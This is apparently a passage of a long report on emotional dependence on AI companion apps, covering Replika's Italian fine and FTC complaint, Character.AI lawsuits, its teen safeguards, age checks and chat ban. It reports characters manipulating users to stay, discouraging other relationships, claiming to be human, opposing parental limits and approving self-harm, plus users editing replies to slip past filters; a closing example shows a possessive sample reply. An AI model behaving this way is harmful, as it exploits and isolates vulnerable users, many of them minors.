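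Luka said its filters for conversations about self-harm and violence recognised certain words, phrases and patterns, then prompted the model to change the subject or offer self-help resources. Human reviewers helped develop the filters, and users could flag replies as offensive. A 2023 safety page also described a button for getting outside help in a crisis, according to Scientific American. These measures address dangerous moments and would do little for someone who chats pleasantly with a companion for six hours every night.

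Replika subscribers could choose a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and De Freitas and colleagues report that roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Luka kept romantic content behind a paywall, partly to keep it away from minors. It proposed a free version for Italy and a paid version that was romantic but not sexual, which would use the customer's payment card as a further age check. A paywall may well exclude some children, but it also lets the company earn more when an adult wants a deeper relationship.

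The letters also give a rare description of how Luka trained its model. The company used reactions such as "love", "funny" and "meaningless", users' ratings of whether a conversation left them happy, neutral or sad, and short extracts from their chats. Asking people how they feel measures well-being better than counting messages does. But a dependent user may be happy during every conversation and still be neglecting the rest of life, so training on these signals would not necessarily discourage dependence.

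### The Italian fine and the American complaint

The Garante suspended its block in June 2023, on condition that Luka improve its age checks, privacy policy and reporting tools. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million for the state of the service on the day of the original order. The Garante's *AI* statement of May 2025 lists three failings: no identified legal basis for processing users' data, an inadequate privacy policy and no working age checks. Luka had insisted that the app had an age gate before the order, but the regulator found none and said the newer system was still deficient in several respects. It ordered Luka to correct the problems and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

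The fine penalised breaches of data protection law, so it did not establish that Replika makes people dependent. It may not be final, since the Garante's statement refers to a pending appeal. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the same regulator's order against OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026). Luka had also disputed the Garante's jurisdiction, claiming to have an office in the Netherlands, but the regulator said the company had supplied no evidence of one. The OpenAI ruling therefore does not settle the outcome of Luka's fine.

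In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Replika. One of them, the Tech Justice Law Project, summarises the complaint in *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025). The groups allege that Replika's developer, Luka, leads users into unhealthy attachments by making its companions as humanlike as possible. They also accuse Luka of promising therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence and inventing testimonials.

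The complaint also says that Replika companions send blurred "romantic" pictures, which lead to an offer of a paid subscription when the user taps on them, and that companions bring up the paid version during emotionally or sexually charged conversations. If this is accurate, Luka was selling upgrades when users were least likely to consider the price calmly. These are allegations by campaigners who want an investigation, not findings by the FTC. Chow also doubted that the agency would be receptive, because its new chair, Andrew Ferguson, had warned regulators against creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses".

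### Well-being as a stated goal

Replika's leaders have consistently presented companionship as good for users. In 2023 Kuyda described the company's mission as providing "a helpful supportive friend". In 2024 she called a romantic relationship with an AI "a very powerful mental wellness tool" and said the company wanted to remove the stigma from such relationships (Hadero, 2024). She may be right about some users, but the claim also suits the commercial interests of a company that charges for romantic features, and it leaves open how Luka would recognise a harmful relationship.

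Luka's statements about safety have focused on children and emergencies. After state attorneys general wrote to chatbot companies in August 2025, a spokesperson said Luka had designed Replika "exclusively for adults aged 18 and over" and listed its age checks, content filters and links to trusted resources, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. Yet the terms of service that the Garante examined in 2023 allowed teenagers aged 13 to 17 to use the app with a parent's permission. The spokesperson did not mention dependence among adults, and Replika still had daily rewards and relationship levels when Rauh and colleagues examined it three months after the statement.

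## Character.AI's teen model, content filters and time reminders, 2024 to 2025

Character.AI designed most of its early safeguards for teenagers and introduced them largely under pressure from lawsuits.

### The Setzer and Texas lawsuits

On 22 October 2024, Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide that February at 14. The founders had built chatbots at Google before leaving to start Character.AI. In August 2024, Google rehired them under a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it a license to Character.AI's technology.

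In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), Garcia argued that the app was a defective product. She accused the company of giving characters human qualities to blur the line between fiction and reality, of targeting children and of failing to warn parents. She also claimed that a much safer design would cause a "negligible, if any, increase in production cost". She may be right about production, but her estimate leaves out any revenue a company would lose if people spent less time with a safer character.

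*Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her statement to a US Senate committee, includes a later court order that details her allegations. Her son began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Over the following months he grew withdrawn, quit his school basketball team and bought a $9.99 monthly subscription. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys, and that when apart they both "get really depressed and go crazy". If this account is accurate, he was emotionally dependent and suffered separation distress. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In his last conversation, the character urged him to "come home".

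On 9 December 2024, two Texas families sued the same defendants on behalf of a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl, in *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024). The girl was nine when she first used the app, which exposed her to "hypersexualized content", according to MPR News' *Lawsuit* (2024). The boy's family alleged that one character described self-harm approvingly. After he complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents.

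According to Tech Policy Press, the boy's family also said the chatbot had convinced him that limiting his free time to two hours a day was serious child abuse. This allegation matters for dependence because a parent's limit is much harder to enforce when the child's companion argues against it. A violence filter might catch a remark about murder but miss a chatbot agreeing with a teenager that a rule is unfair, because that looks like ordinary friendliness. The families asked the court to order the app taken offline until the company fixed it.

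### The May 2025 ruling and the settlement

The defendants asked the court in Orlando to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress and let the rest go ahead. Judges assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Character.AI had harmed anyone.

Conway accepted that the app was a product, but only for claims about defects in the app itself, not "ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of design choices included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering. The company also argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the characters' words. Conway allowed it to assert that right but was "not prepared" to treat the model's output as speech at that stage,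 because the company had not explained what made the output expressive.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman argues that the distinction between defects and expression is illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Goldman also cites an Illinois ruling that rejected addiction claims against the game platform Roblox. The court thought "addictive" was just another way of saying that the platform was engaging.

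The distinction works better for age checks, which don't depend on what the characters say, than for a character's possessiveness, which exists only in its words. A court order to train a character to be less possessive would change what it says, and so would raise the free-speech question that Conway left open. The Illinois objection is weaker here, since Garcia described a boy who gave up other activities and could not bear a day without the character.

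Neither lawsuit reached a trial, so no jury decided whether the app's design had contributed to Sewell's death. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, a court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026), and the parties did not disclose the terms.

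### Content safeguards and attachment safeguards

Character.AI announced its first changes on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company said it had already been investing in safety for six months (Anderson, 2024, *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*), so the changes were not all a reaction to her lawsuit. It announced a larger set on 12 December, three days after the Texas families sued, and added reports for parents in March 2025.

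These measures are either content safeguards, which address what messages contain, such as sex, violence or encouragement of self-harm, or attachment safeguards, which address the user's bond with a character or reliance on it, for example by limiting time or stopping the character from begging the user to stay. The difference matters because a 15-year-old who talks to a friendly character until three every morning and has stopped seeing friends may be badly dependent without sending or receiving a message that breaks a content rule.

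| Safeguard | What triggers it | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for under-18s | The age on the account | Content |
| Stricter classifiers for under-18s | A reply that looks sensitive | Content |
| Smaller choice of characters | The age on the account | Content |
| Ban on editing characters' replies | The age on the account | Content |
| Suicide-prevention pop-up | Language about suicide or self-harm | Content |
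| Time notice | An hour-long session | Attachment |
| "Not a real person" disclaimer | Any chat | Attachment |
| Reports for parents | The teenager invites a parent | Attachment |

Five of the eight safeguards mainly target content. The other three inform the user or a parent but don't change how the character behaves towards the user. A character could still say it was lonely without the user, as long as it used acceptable language.

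### The under-18 model and its filters

Character.AI developed its teen model in about a month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). Garcia's complaint says that by then the company had stopped building models from scratch and instead post-trained open ones such as Meta's Llama. It probably made the teen model the same way, by training it to prefer tamer replies. The company said it wanted to steer the model away from "sensitive or suggestive content". TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes the change as an end to romance for minors.

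Post-training only makes an unwanted reply less likely, so the company also uses classifiers. A classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a piece of text belongs to a category, such as sexual content. The app can block any text whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold were 0.7 for adults and 0.3 for teenagers, the app would show a kissing scene that scored 0.4 to adults but block it for teenagers. A lower threshold blocks more harmful replies but also more harmless ones, such as a scene from *Romeo and Juliet*.

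Character.AI does not publish its thresholds. Its guidelines, which ConductAtlas reproduces, describe the teen classifiers as "additional and more conservative". They also say that teenagers can choose only from a narrower set of the hundreds of millions of user-created characters. This probably removes many characters made solely for romance or violence, but teenagers can bond just as strongly with a popular, harmless character.

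The ban on editing closed a way around the filters. *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* explains that users could previously rewrite a character's reply to add material that the app might otherwise block. A language model continues from the conversation so far, so an explicit line inserted by the user makes another explicit line more likely. After the change, minors could still try to steer a character with their own messages.

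The rule against romance is the content rule most relevant to attachment. Garcia's lawsuit quotes the Daenerys character asking her son to be faithful to the character and ignore the romantic interest of other women. A strict romance filter would probably block that message, which was a direct attempt to discourage other relationships. But people also become attached to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or parents. A romance filter would have made no difference to the user in the survey by Zhang and colleagues who asked a chatbot to be a "pretend parent".

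The teen model and other age-based restrictions depend on the age on the account, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 gets the adult model, the adult filters and the full range of characters. In January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General alleged that children could still get past the company's newer age checks by entering a false birth date.

After several hundred affectionate messages, a model is likely to continue in the same tone, which can gradually weaken the behaviour it learned in post-training. A classifier that reads one reply at a time will also miss a meaning that has built up over weeks. For example, "come home" is innocent in most conversations. A filter could recognise it as dangerous only if it took earlier messages into account, including any in which the user had mentioned suicide.

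The company also had a commercial reason not to make the teen model too cautious. Dominic Perella, its interim chief executive, told Axios that models for entertainment should be "fun to talk to" and that the company wanted the platform to be both "engaging and safe". An adventure story can stay engaging without explicit scenes, but the two goals conflict when the main risk is that a teenager finds the story too hard to leave.

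### The suicide-prevention pop-up

When Character.AI detects language about suicide or self-harm, it can show a pop-up directing the user to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, an American telephone service. Like Replika's crisis filters, the pop-up doesn't limit ordinary use. It could still help a dependent user who has stopped confiding in people, because it interrupts the conversation with the character and refers the user to a human they can talk to.

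Garcia told the Senate that her son had confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, and that the platform had no way to protect him or notify an adult. As the company described it, the pop-up gave the user a number to call but did not alert a parent, so a teenager in crisis would still have to decide to call.

The pop-up also depends on the system detecting a crisis. Futurism tested several suicide-focused chatbots after the company announced the pop-up and found that it rarely appeared, even when testers said explicitly and urgently that they were suicidal. Little had changed weeks later. The tests show that the company announced the safeguard before it worked reliably, but not how well later versions worked.

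Role-play makes it harder to detect suicide risk, because a user who writes that a knight wants to die may be telling a tragic story or talking about themselves. Users will learn to ignore a pop-up that appears after every such line, but limiting it to clear statements in the user's own voice may miss a teenager who is speaking through a character. Missing that teenager is much worse than spoiling a scene for a few seconds, so there is a strong case for showing the pop-up too often.

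### The notice after an hour

The December announcement also promised a notice after an hour-long session. This was the most direct response to complaints about addiction, but it was not as far along as the content measures, and the company said it was still "in the process" of adding such features. Teenagers could at first dismiss the reminder by clicking a box, though Axios reported the company planned to remove this option "eventually".

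A time reminder can help people who have lost track of time. Someone who meant to chat for twenty minutes may see it, remember their homework and stop. Dependent users often know how long they have been chatting and carry on anyway, so they learn nothing from the reminder. It probably works best for people who are attached, or merely absorbed, and least well for those who have already tried to cut down.

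The notice also counts time by session, so heavy use spread across a day may not trigger it. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that the average user of the mobile app spent 98 minutes a day on it in 2024. A person who did this in one sitting would see the notice, but someone who opened the app for four sessions of about 25 minutes might never see it. A limit based on the daily total would treat both users the same. The notice also works the same way at any time of day, although an hour that begins at one in the morning is much more likely to reduce the user's sleep.

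A user who follows the time reminder still has to leave the conversation. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, about a quarter of Character.AI's replies to a goodbye were manipulative. The app may therefore suggest a break while the character, whom the user cares about, asks them to stay. Training characters to accept a goodbye would make the reminder more useful.

### The disclaimer

In December 2024, Character.AI began replacing its warning that "everything characters say is made up" with more detailed wording to make clear that the user was talking to an AI and not a real person. Unlike the time notice, the disclaimer doesn't depend on how long or how often someone uses the app.

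The company's disclaimer could correct a false belief that makes a bond stronger. Garcia alleged that her son was not mature enough to understand that Daenerys was not real, and that many characters insisted they were people when asked. The disclaimer is unlikely to convince a child if the character contradicts it a moment later. It would be more convincing if the character stopped claiming to be human.

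Many people become attached to a companion while knowing that it is software. Replika users grieved when an update changed their companions, even though they had designed the companions themselves. For such users, a disclaimer repeats what they already accept. It might prevent deception, which is worthwhile in itself, but it is a weak safeguard against dependence.

### Reports for parents

In December 2024, parents had no clear way of knowing that their children used Character.AI unless the children told them or they noticed the app on a phone. Axios reported that the parents of all three children in the Florida and Texas lawsuits had not known their children used it. In March 2025, the company introduced Parental Insights (Waters, 2025, *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*). According to the eSafety Commissioner, the feature lets parents see reports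 on their child's activity and time spent on the app.

The report to parents comes closest of these measures to detecting dependence. The company can count hours but cannot see whether a teenager has quit a team or stopped sleeping. Parents often can, and the report may help them connect such changes to the app. Sewell's parents had noticed changes and found him a therapist, but neither they nor the therapist knew about the app. A report showing hours of daily use might have given them all a better explanation than social media.

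The feature's main weakness is that a parent needs an invitation from the teenager. A teenager who hides the app is unlikely to send one, and a teenager who has sent one could presumably open a second account. Protect Young Eyes, which reviews apps for parents, also complains that the feature offers no meaningful controls. A parent who sees five hours a day in the report still has to limit the phone itself or persuade the child to stop. That conversation can be difficult, especially if the child has come to see any limit as abuse, as the Texas boy allegedly did.

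### Evidence on use and safety

There is little evidence that these measures reduced the time people spent on the app. Sensor Tower put average use at 98 minutes a day in 2024, while public reporting that Garcia cited in September 2025 put it at "more than two hours". The two figures may cover different users and devices, so use did not necessarily rise. They also combine adults with minors, which could hide a fall among teenagers.

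Changes in user numbers are also hard to interpret. According to The Information, Perella told staff in September 2024 that user growth had slowed sharply, partly because of the return to school. The main safeguards came later, so a simple before-and-after comparison could credit them with a slowdown that had already begun.

Character.AI could have obtained much better evidence by testing its hour notice on randomly chosen users, as Chai did with its reward model. It could have shown the notice to a random half of its teenage users for a month, then compared how long each group stayed after the first hour and how often each chatted late at night. It could also have surveyed both groups about sleep and failed attempts to cut down. Withholding a suicide pop-up for an experiment would be hard to justify, but withholding a time reminder carries far less risk.

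Most outside assessments of the measures were negative. The Texas families called the safety features "illusory and ineffective" in their complaint, which they filed before the December changes. In April 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) rated the app's overall risk "Unacceptable" and advised against any use by minors, though it acknowledged some guardrails for teenagers.

The families' lawyers sounded much more positive after the settlement, when their firm and Character.AI issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety over the previous year. The statement is weak evidence that the filters and reminders had worked, because the two parties had just ended a lawsuit and the statement also covered later, stricter changes.

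After spending most of the previous year improving its content controls, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors. It cited concerns about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

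## Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Unlike the company's earlier filters and notices, the ban stopped the conversations themselves, so it could help even a teenager who had become dependent on a character that never produced inappropriate content. But it affects only users whom the company can identify as minors.

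### The company's reasons

According to SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens from speaking* (2025), Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators about the content teenagers might encounter and the effects of open-ended chat "even when content controls work perfectly". The company acknowledged a possible harm that filters could not prevent, but it attributed the concern to others and did not say that chatting had hurt anyone.

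Harrison Dupré notes in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. The omission of research is more disappointing, because Character.AI was better placed than anyone to find out how common dependence was. It could see how long teenagers chatted, how late at night, and how often they wrote that they wanted to stop. Even rough figures would have helped parents, as well as other companies deciding whether to adopt a similar ban.

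Outside pressure probably explains much of the announcement's timing. The FTC was already examining how seven companies' chatbots affect children, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). The announcement also came a day after two US senators proposed banning companion chatbots for minors.

Karandeep Anand, who had become chief executive that June, changed his public position quickly. In August he told Wired that his six-year-old daughter loved the app, and that its disclaimers made clear it was only role-play and entertainment. In late October he told The New York Times that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment".

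### From two hours a day to zero

After the announcement, the company first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and said it would gradually lower the limit to zero by 25 November. Unlike the earlier one-hour notice, this limit was based on total daily use. The average mobile user had spent 98 minutes a day on the app in 2024, so the two-hour limit mainly affected the heaviest users at first. They had less than four weeks to get used to having no chat at all.

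In place of chat, the company promised ways to make videos, stories and streams with characters. Minors could still generate images and reread old conversations, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Old chats let a teenager keep a record of something that mattered, though rereading them every night could make it harder to move on.

The Kentucky Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) describes Stories as a feature in which users choose AI characters and set up scenarios between them. This presumably gives teenagers fewer chances to confide in a character and get a personal answer, so it should encourage less dependence than chat. But Kentucky alleges that Stories exposes minors to violence and to explicit and romantic relationships. If so, the company has reversed its earlier approach, which restricted content but did little to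 limit users' bonds with characters.

### What the characters meant to teenagers

How well the new features replace chat depends on what a teenager used it for. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) analysed what 4,172 people wrote on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group messaging service. Half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17, and most had created their own characters. The researchers identified three broad purposes: managing emotions, experimenting creatively, and working out one's own identity.

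Stories and videos could suit someone who enjoys inventing adventures about dragon riders, but they are a poor substitute for a character that a 15-year-old talks to after being bullied at school. They therefore probably work least well for the teenagers who relied on characters for comfort, and those teenagers are also more likely to be dependent. Blake and colleagues studied enthusiasts who had joined a forum to discuss the app, so their results don't show how many ordinary users fall into each group.

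Some teenagers were already describing this kind of reliance in Reddit posts. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) collected posts from 260 Reddit communities, used a language model to pick out those probably written by people aged 13 to 17, and analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Users described AI companions as a source of comfort and a place to rehearse relationships, but also described emotional dependence, companions replacing people, and disruption to their schoolwork and social lives.

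Platform changes and service interruptions could turn this attachment into distress. Users who knew the companion was artificial could still feel guilt, grief or obligation towards it. This resembles the reaction of Replika users after the company removed erotic role-play, and it suggests that teenagers can also experience the loss of a chatbot as the loss of a relationship.

The posts are evidence of how losing a companion can hurt, but they cannot show how common such reactions are. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for words associated with attachment, distress and overuse, so their sample contains far more unhappy users than a random one would. They also did not set out to study Character.AI's ban, and their work does not show how many teenagers it hurt.

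### How the company checks ages

A ban on minors depends on age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. Until late 2025, Character.AI relied on whatever birth date a user entered, according to the Kentucky complaint. The new system has four steps:

1. **Stated age.** The user gives a birth date, and the app restricts anyone who admits to being under 18.
2. **Inferred age.** A model built by the company estimates whether the user is a minor from their behaviour.
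3. **Face.** A user who disputes the model's verdict can take a selfie, which the identity-checking company Persona uses to estimate their age.
4. **Identity document.** If the selfie check fails, Persona asks for an official document.

PiunikaWeb's *character ai age verification rollout currently restricted to us* (2025) gives the order of the last three steps. That order matches the advice in Persona's *Verifying Age* to start with easy methods and ask for documents only when necessary. Persona also warns that no single technology is perfectly accurate for everyone.

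According to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, the company's model assesses both new and existing users, based on the types of character they talk to and other data from the site and third parties. Anand said it also analyses users' chats and connected accounts. A mention of tomorrow's maths test is a fairly strong clue that a user is a minor. A taste for high-school romance is a weak clue, because plenty of 30-year-olds enjoy the same stories. The model has to combine many such clues into one estimate of age, and it will have very few for an account opened an hour ago.

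A selfie gives independent evidence of age, but it cannot reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A service can allow for this by requiring users to look at least 22, for example, but many 19-year-olds would then have to show a document proving their age.

The selfie and document checks mainly let adults regain access after the model wrongly flags them as minors. A 15-year-old who enters a false birth date and isn't flagged never has to take these checks, so the strongest evidence of age isn't used to find the minors the model misses. A few of the minors it does flag may also get back in by passing the selfie check.

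The system also reduces privacy, because the company has to analyse conversations that may be very personal to guess ages from behaviour. It says it never sees identity documents, and Persona deletes them after a week, according to another article by PiunikaWeb (2025). Discord goes further with selfies by estimating age on the user's own device, so neither Discord nor its contractors receive the picture. Garcia called Character.AI's plan for age checks "meaningless without transparency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). She has a point, because parents cannot judge how well the checks work unless they know how many minors get through.

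### How many mistakes to expect

Even an accurate model makes many mistakes when it classifies millions of people. Suppose an app has 20 million users, 10% of whom are minors, and its model correctly identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| Model's verdict | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a minor | 1,800,000 | 900,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Not flagged | 200,000 | 17,100,000 | 17,300,000 |
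| Total | 2,000,000 | 18,000,000 | 20,000,000 |

The model misses 200,000 minors and wrongly flags 900,000 adults, so a third of the people it flags are adults. Adults outnumber minors nine to one on this app, so even a small error rate among them produces many errors.

Adults make up a larger share of flagged users if the model checks only people who say they are adults, since the app doesn't need a model to find minors who admit their age. Suppose 18 million users say they are adults and 500,000 of them are lying. With the same error rates, the model would catch 450,000 of these minors, miss 50,000 and wrongly flag 875,000 adults. About two-thirds of the people it flagged would be adults.

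These error rates are invented, but Namvarpour and colleagues provide real ones for a related task. In a test on 1,000 Reddit posts, their classifier found 74% of those labelled as coming from teenagers. Their other figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the rest. If a model with those rates classified the 20 million users in the table, it would miss 520,000 minors and wrongly flag 288,000 adults. It would wrongly flag fewer adults than the invented model but miss far more minors. Character.AI's model uses more information than a single post, so it may do better. But the researchers could not verify the ages of the Reddit users, so their classifier's true accuracy is uncertain.

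A company can usually miss fewer minors by lowering the confidence threshold at which its model flags a user as underage, but it will then wrongly flag more adults. A wrongly flagged adult has to take a selfie and perhaps show a document, while a missed minor gets unlimited chat with characters designed for adults. This is a good reason to set the threshold low, as long as adults can correct mistakes quickly. The company may still be tempted to raise it, because some adults will leave rather than submit a selfie.

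During the rollout, the app flagged some adults before giving them a way to verify their age, according to RoboRhythms' user guide *Character AI age assurance pop up appears*. Most of them reportedly kept access to chat while they waited. That was reasonable for the adults, but flagged 16-year-olds presumably kept access too, since the company could not yet tell them apart from adults.

### How many minors used the app

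Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users at the time of the announcement, and fewer than 10% of them had reported being under 18. Anand gave these figures to The New York Times, according to aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. They imply that fewer than 2 million monthly users had said they were minors.

A year later, state attorneys general gave the bankruptcy court a similar count from the company's own records. People had created more than 21.6 million American accounts by 13 March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of these, also just under 10%, had a declared age under 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

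Anand counted people active in a given month, apparently worldwide, while the attorneys general counted all American accounts created since the service began, including abandoned and duplicate accounts. Some teenagers who signed up in 2022 had also turned 18 by 2025. The 2.1 million accounts therefore do not represent 2.1 million children who lost chat in November 2025.

Both counts put minors at a tenth of the audience, but their agreement doesn't confirm that figure because both rely on the age users gave. Character.AI's terms set a minimum age of 13, or 16 in Europe, so younger children had to lie about their age to sign up. Older teenagers could lie to avoid the stricter filters. The attorneys general think the company probably classified a significant amount of minors' data as adults'. The true number of minors was almost certainly higher than the declared number, but neither count shows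 by how much.

Blake and colleagues found that half of the most engaged Discord users were aged 13 to 17. This suggests that teenagers were more important to the community than a 10% share implies. But it does not settle what share of the app's users were teenagers either, because a popular app can have mostly adult users and still attract mostly teenagers to its fan forum.

The ban makes declared ages less reliable because it gives teenagers more reason to lie. Before the ban, a teenager who claimed to be 20 got looser filters and a wider choice of characters. Afterwards, the same lie determined whether they could use open-ended chat at all. A fall in the number of declared minors could therefore mean that teenagers have left, or that they have opened new accounts with a different birth year.

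### After the deadline

The new age checks were only partly in place on 25 November. PiunikaWeb reported that day that users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand had seen no interruptions, and that even some American adults had never encountered the checks. The eSafety Commissioner tells Australians that the ban took effect on the same date. But after Kentucky sued, Character.AI described the ban as covering under-18s "in the U.S.", according to LegalReader, perhaps only because it was responding to an American lawsuit. For a time, the new checks probably did little to stop teenagers outside the United States who had given a false age.

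Evasion was also possible in the United States. The Kentucky complaint recounts an investigation by the television programme 60 Minutes, broadcast on 7 December 2025, in which researchers logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-prevention message to continue chatting. The researchers ran this test after the October announcement, but possibly before the November deadline. New accounts are also the hardest for a behavioural model to judge. The test shows that a false birthday could still work at first, but not whether the company would have caught the account after a week of use.

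In October 2026, the attorneys general still objected that minors could get around the ban, that it did not cover Stories, and that it was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, also describes the restrictions as incomplete and voluntary. The states want any buyer to restrict open-ended chat for minors and to check ages using more than a declared birth date.

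A teenager shut out of Character.AI can also download another companion app, which might be worse. De Freitas and colleagues audited how apps respond when users say goodbye, and found manipulative replies about twice as often on Talkie and PolyBuzz as on Character.AI. If many teenagers moved to those two apps, the ban could have reduced their dependence on Character.AI while making it harder for them to log off. One company's ban cannot prevent this, which is an argument for rules that apply to all companion apps.

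Character.AI reported about 20 million monthly users when it announced the ban and about 12 million a year later, although the second figure may date from before the ban took effect. Even if it does not, the loss of declared minors could explain only about 2 million of the 8 million drop. The rest would have to come from minors who had claimed to be adults, adults who left for other reasons, or a change in how the company counted users.

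Lower use of Character.AI would be a poor measure of success, because the ban almost guarantees that some teenagers spend less time there, and they may spend that time asleep, with friends, or on another app such as Talkie. A better test would compare 17-year-old users, who lost chat, with users who had just turned 18 and kept it. Researchers could survey both groups before the ban and several months later about sleep, loneliness, time with friends and use of other apps. If the 17-year-olds became lonelier for a month and then slept better than the 18-year-olds, that would support the ban but show that chat should have been withdrawn more gently.

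### Was the withdrawal too sudden?

Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project represents several of the families who sued, called the ban a "good first step". She also told Nolan that the company had not addressed "the possible psychological impact of suddenly disabling access to young users", given how dependent some had become.

Replika's most attached users reacted worst to a sudden change, which supports her concern. The Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed suggest that teenagers can feel similar grief. A teenager who has told nobody but a character about their suicidal thoughts could lose their only confidant when the chat ends, and although that confidant may have been dangerous, removing it does not give the teenager a better one.

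Character.AI handled the change better than Replika did. It announced the date, lowered the time limit in stages and left old chats readable, whereas Replika's users got no warning and felt rejected by companions they could still talk to. Still, less than four weeks is a short time to find other support. The schedule was the same for everyone, so a teenager who chatted for six hours a day had no more time to adjust than one who chatted for ten minutes.

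The gradual limit also helped only minors whom the company had already identified. A teenager who had claimed to be 20 could keep chatting without a limit until the model flagged the account, perhaps months later. Unless the company gave teenagers identified late their own transition period, they would lose open-ended chat all at once. They may include some of the most dependent users, since someone who cannot bear to lose a character has a strong reason to lie about their age.

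If open-ended chat was harming some teenagers, keeping it open longer would have prolonged that harm, so Jain's objection does not show that the company should have waited. But Character.AI could have refused chat to new minors immediately and given existing users individual schedules. Without needing a long trial first, it could also have encouraged each teenager to name a person they could talk to, and trained characters to support the change in their final conversations. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that calls for notice, help with the transition and chat histories that users can take with them when a companion disappears.

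### Adults with the same characters

Jain also objects that the changes "do not address the underlying design features that facilitate these emotional dependencies", which also affect adults. She told Bloomberg Law, in an interview quoted by Bloomberg Government, that the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently". But Matthew Bergman, another lawyer for the families, said that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company take responsibility in this way.

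Jain is right about the design. Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chat for minors, new age checks and a non-profit research body called the AI Safety Lab, but none of these requires its characters to treat adults differently. If open-ended chat can harm a teenager even when every filter works, the risk does not end when the user turns 18. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, some adult users of Character.AI complained of emotional dependence and of withdrawing from other people.

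There are still good reasons to treat adults differently. The American Psychological Association, in a health advisory quoted in the Kentucky complaint, warns that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intent. They may also struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding. Adults generally have a stronger claim to decide how to spend their time, and many enjoy these characters without becoming dependent. These reasons justify letting adults keep open-ended chat, but not with characters that plead with them to stay.

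The design of the adult characters also affects minors. In the illustration with 20 million users, the model missed 200,000 minors, who would all get the adult version of the app. If the company trained the adult characters to accept a goodbye and to encourage friendships with people, these minors would benefit without being identified. Safer adult characters would also make age assurance mistakes less serious, so the company could ask fewer people for selfies and documents.

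The ban may even have made such a change harder for the company to afford, because without teenagers' chats it now depends more on keeping adults, including those who find it hardest to leave.

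## Training a model to encourage less dependence

Time reminders and age checks don't change how a character behaves. That behavior comes from post-training, so a company can change it by post-training the model again with a different goal. It can train on examples of better replies, subtract a penalty for dependence from the reward, or alter the model's internal activity as it generates replies. Any of these would change the replies every user sees, including the adults and unidentified minors whom Character.AI's ban did not reach.

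### Preference pairs

Preference data consists of pairs of replies to the same message, with the better one labeled. For example, a user might write at midnight, "I should sleep. My sister's visiting tomorrow and I'm a bit nervous." A reply that reinforces dependence might be "Don't go yet. She's never understood you like I do, and it's so lonely here without you." A warm reply that doesn't might be "Sleep well! Ask her about the new job first, since you said she loves talking about it." A developer who wants less dependence would label the second reply as better.

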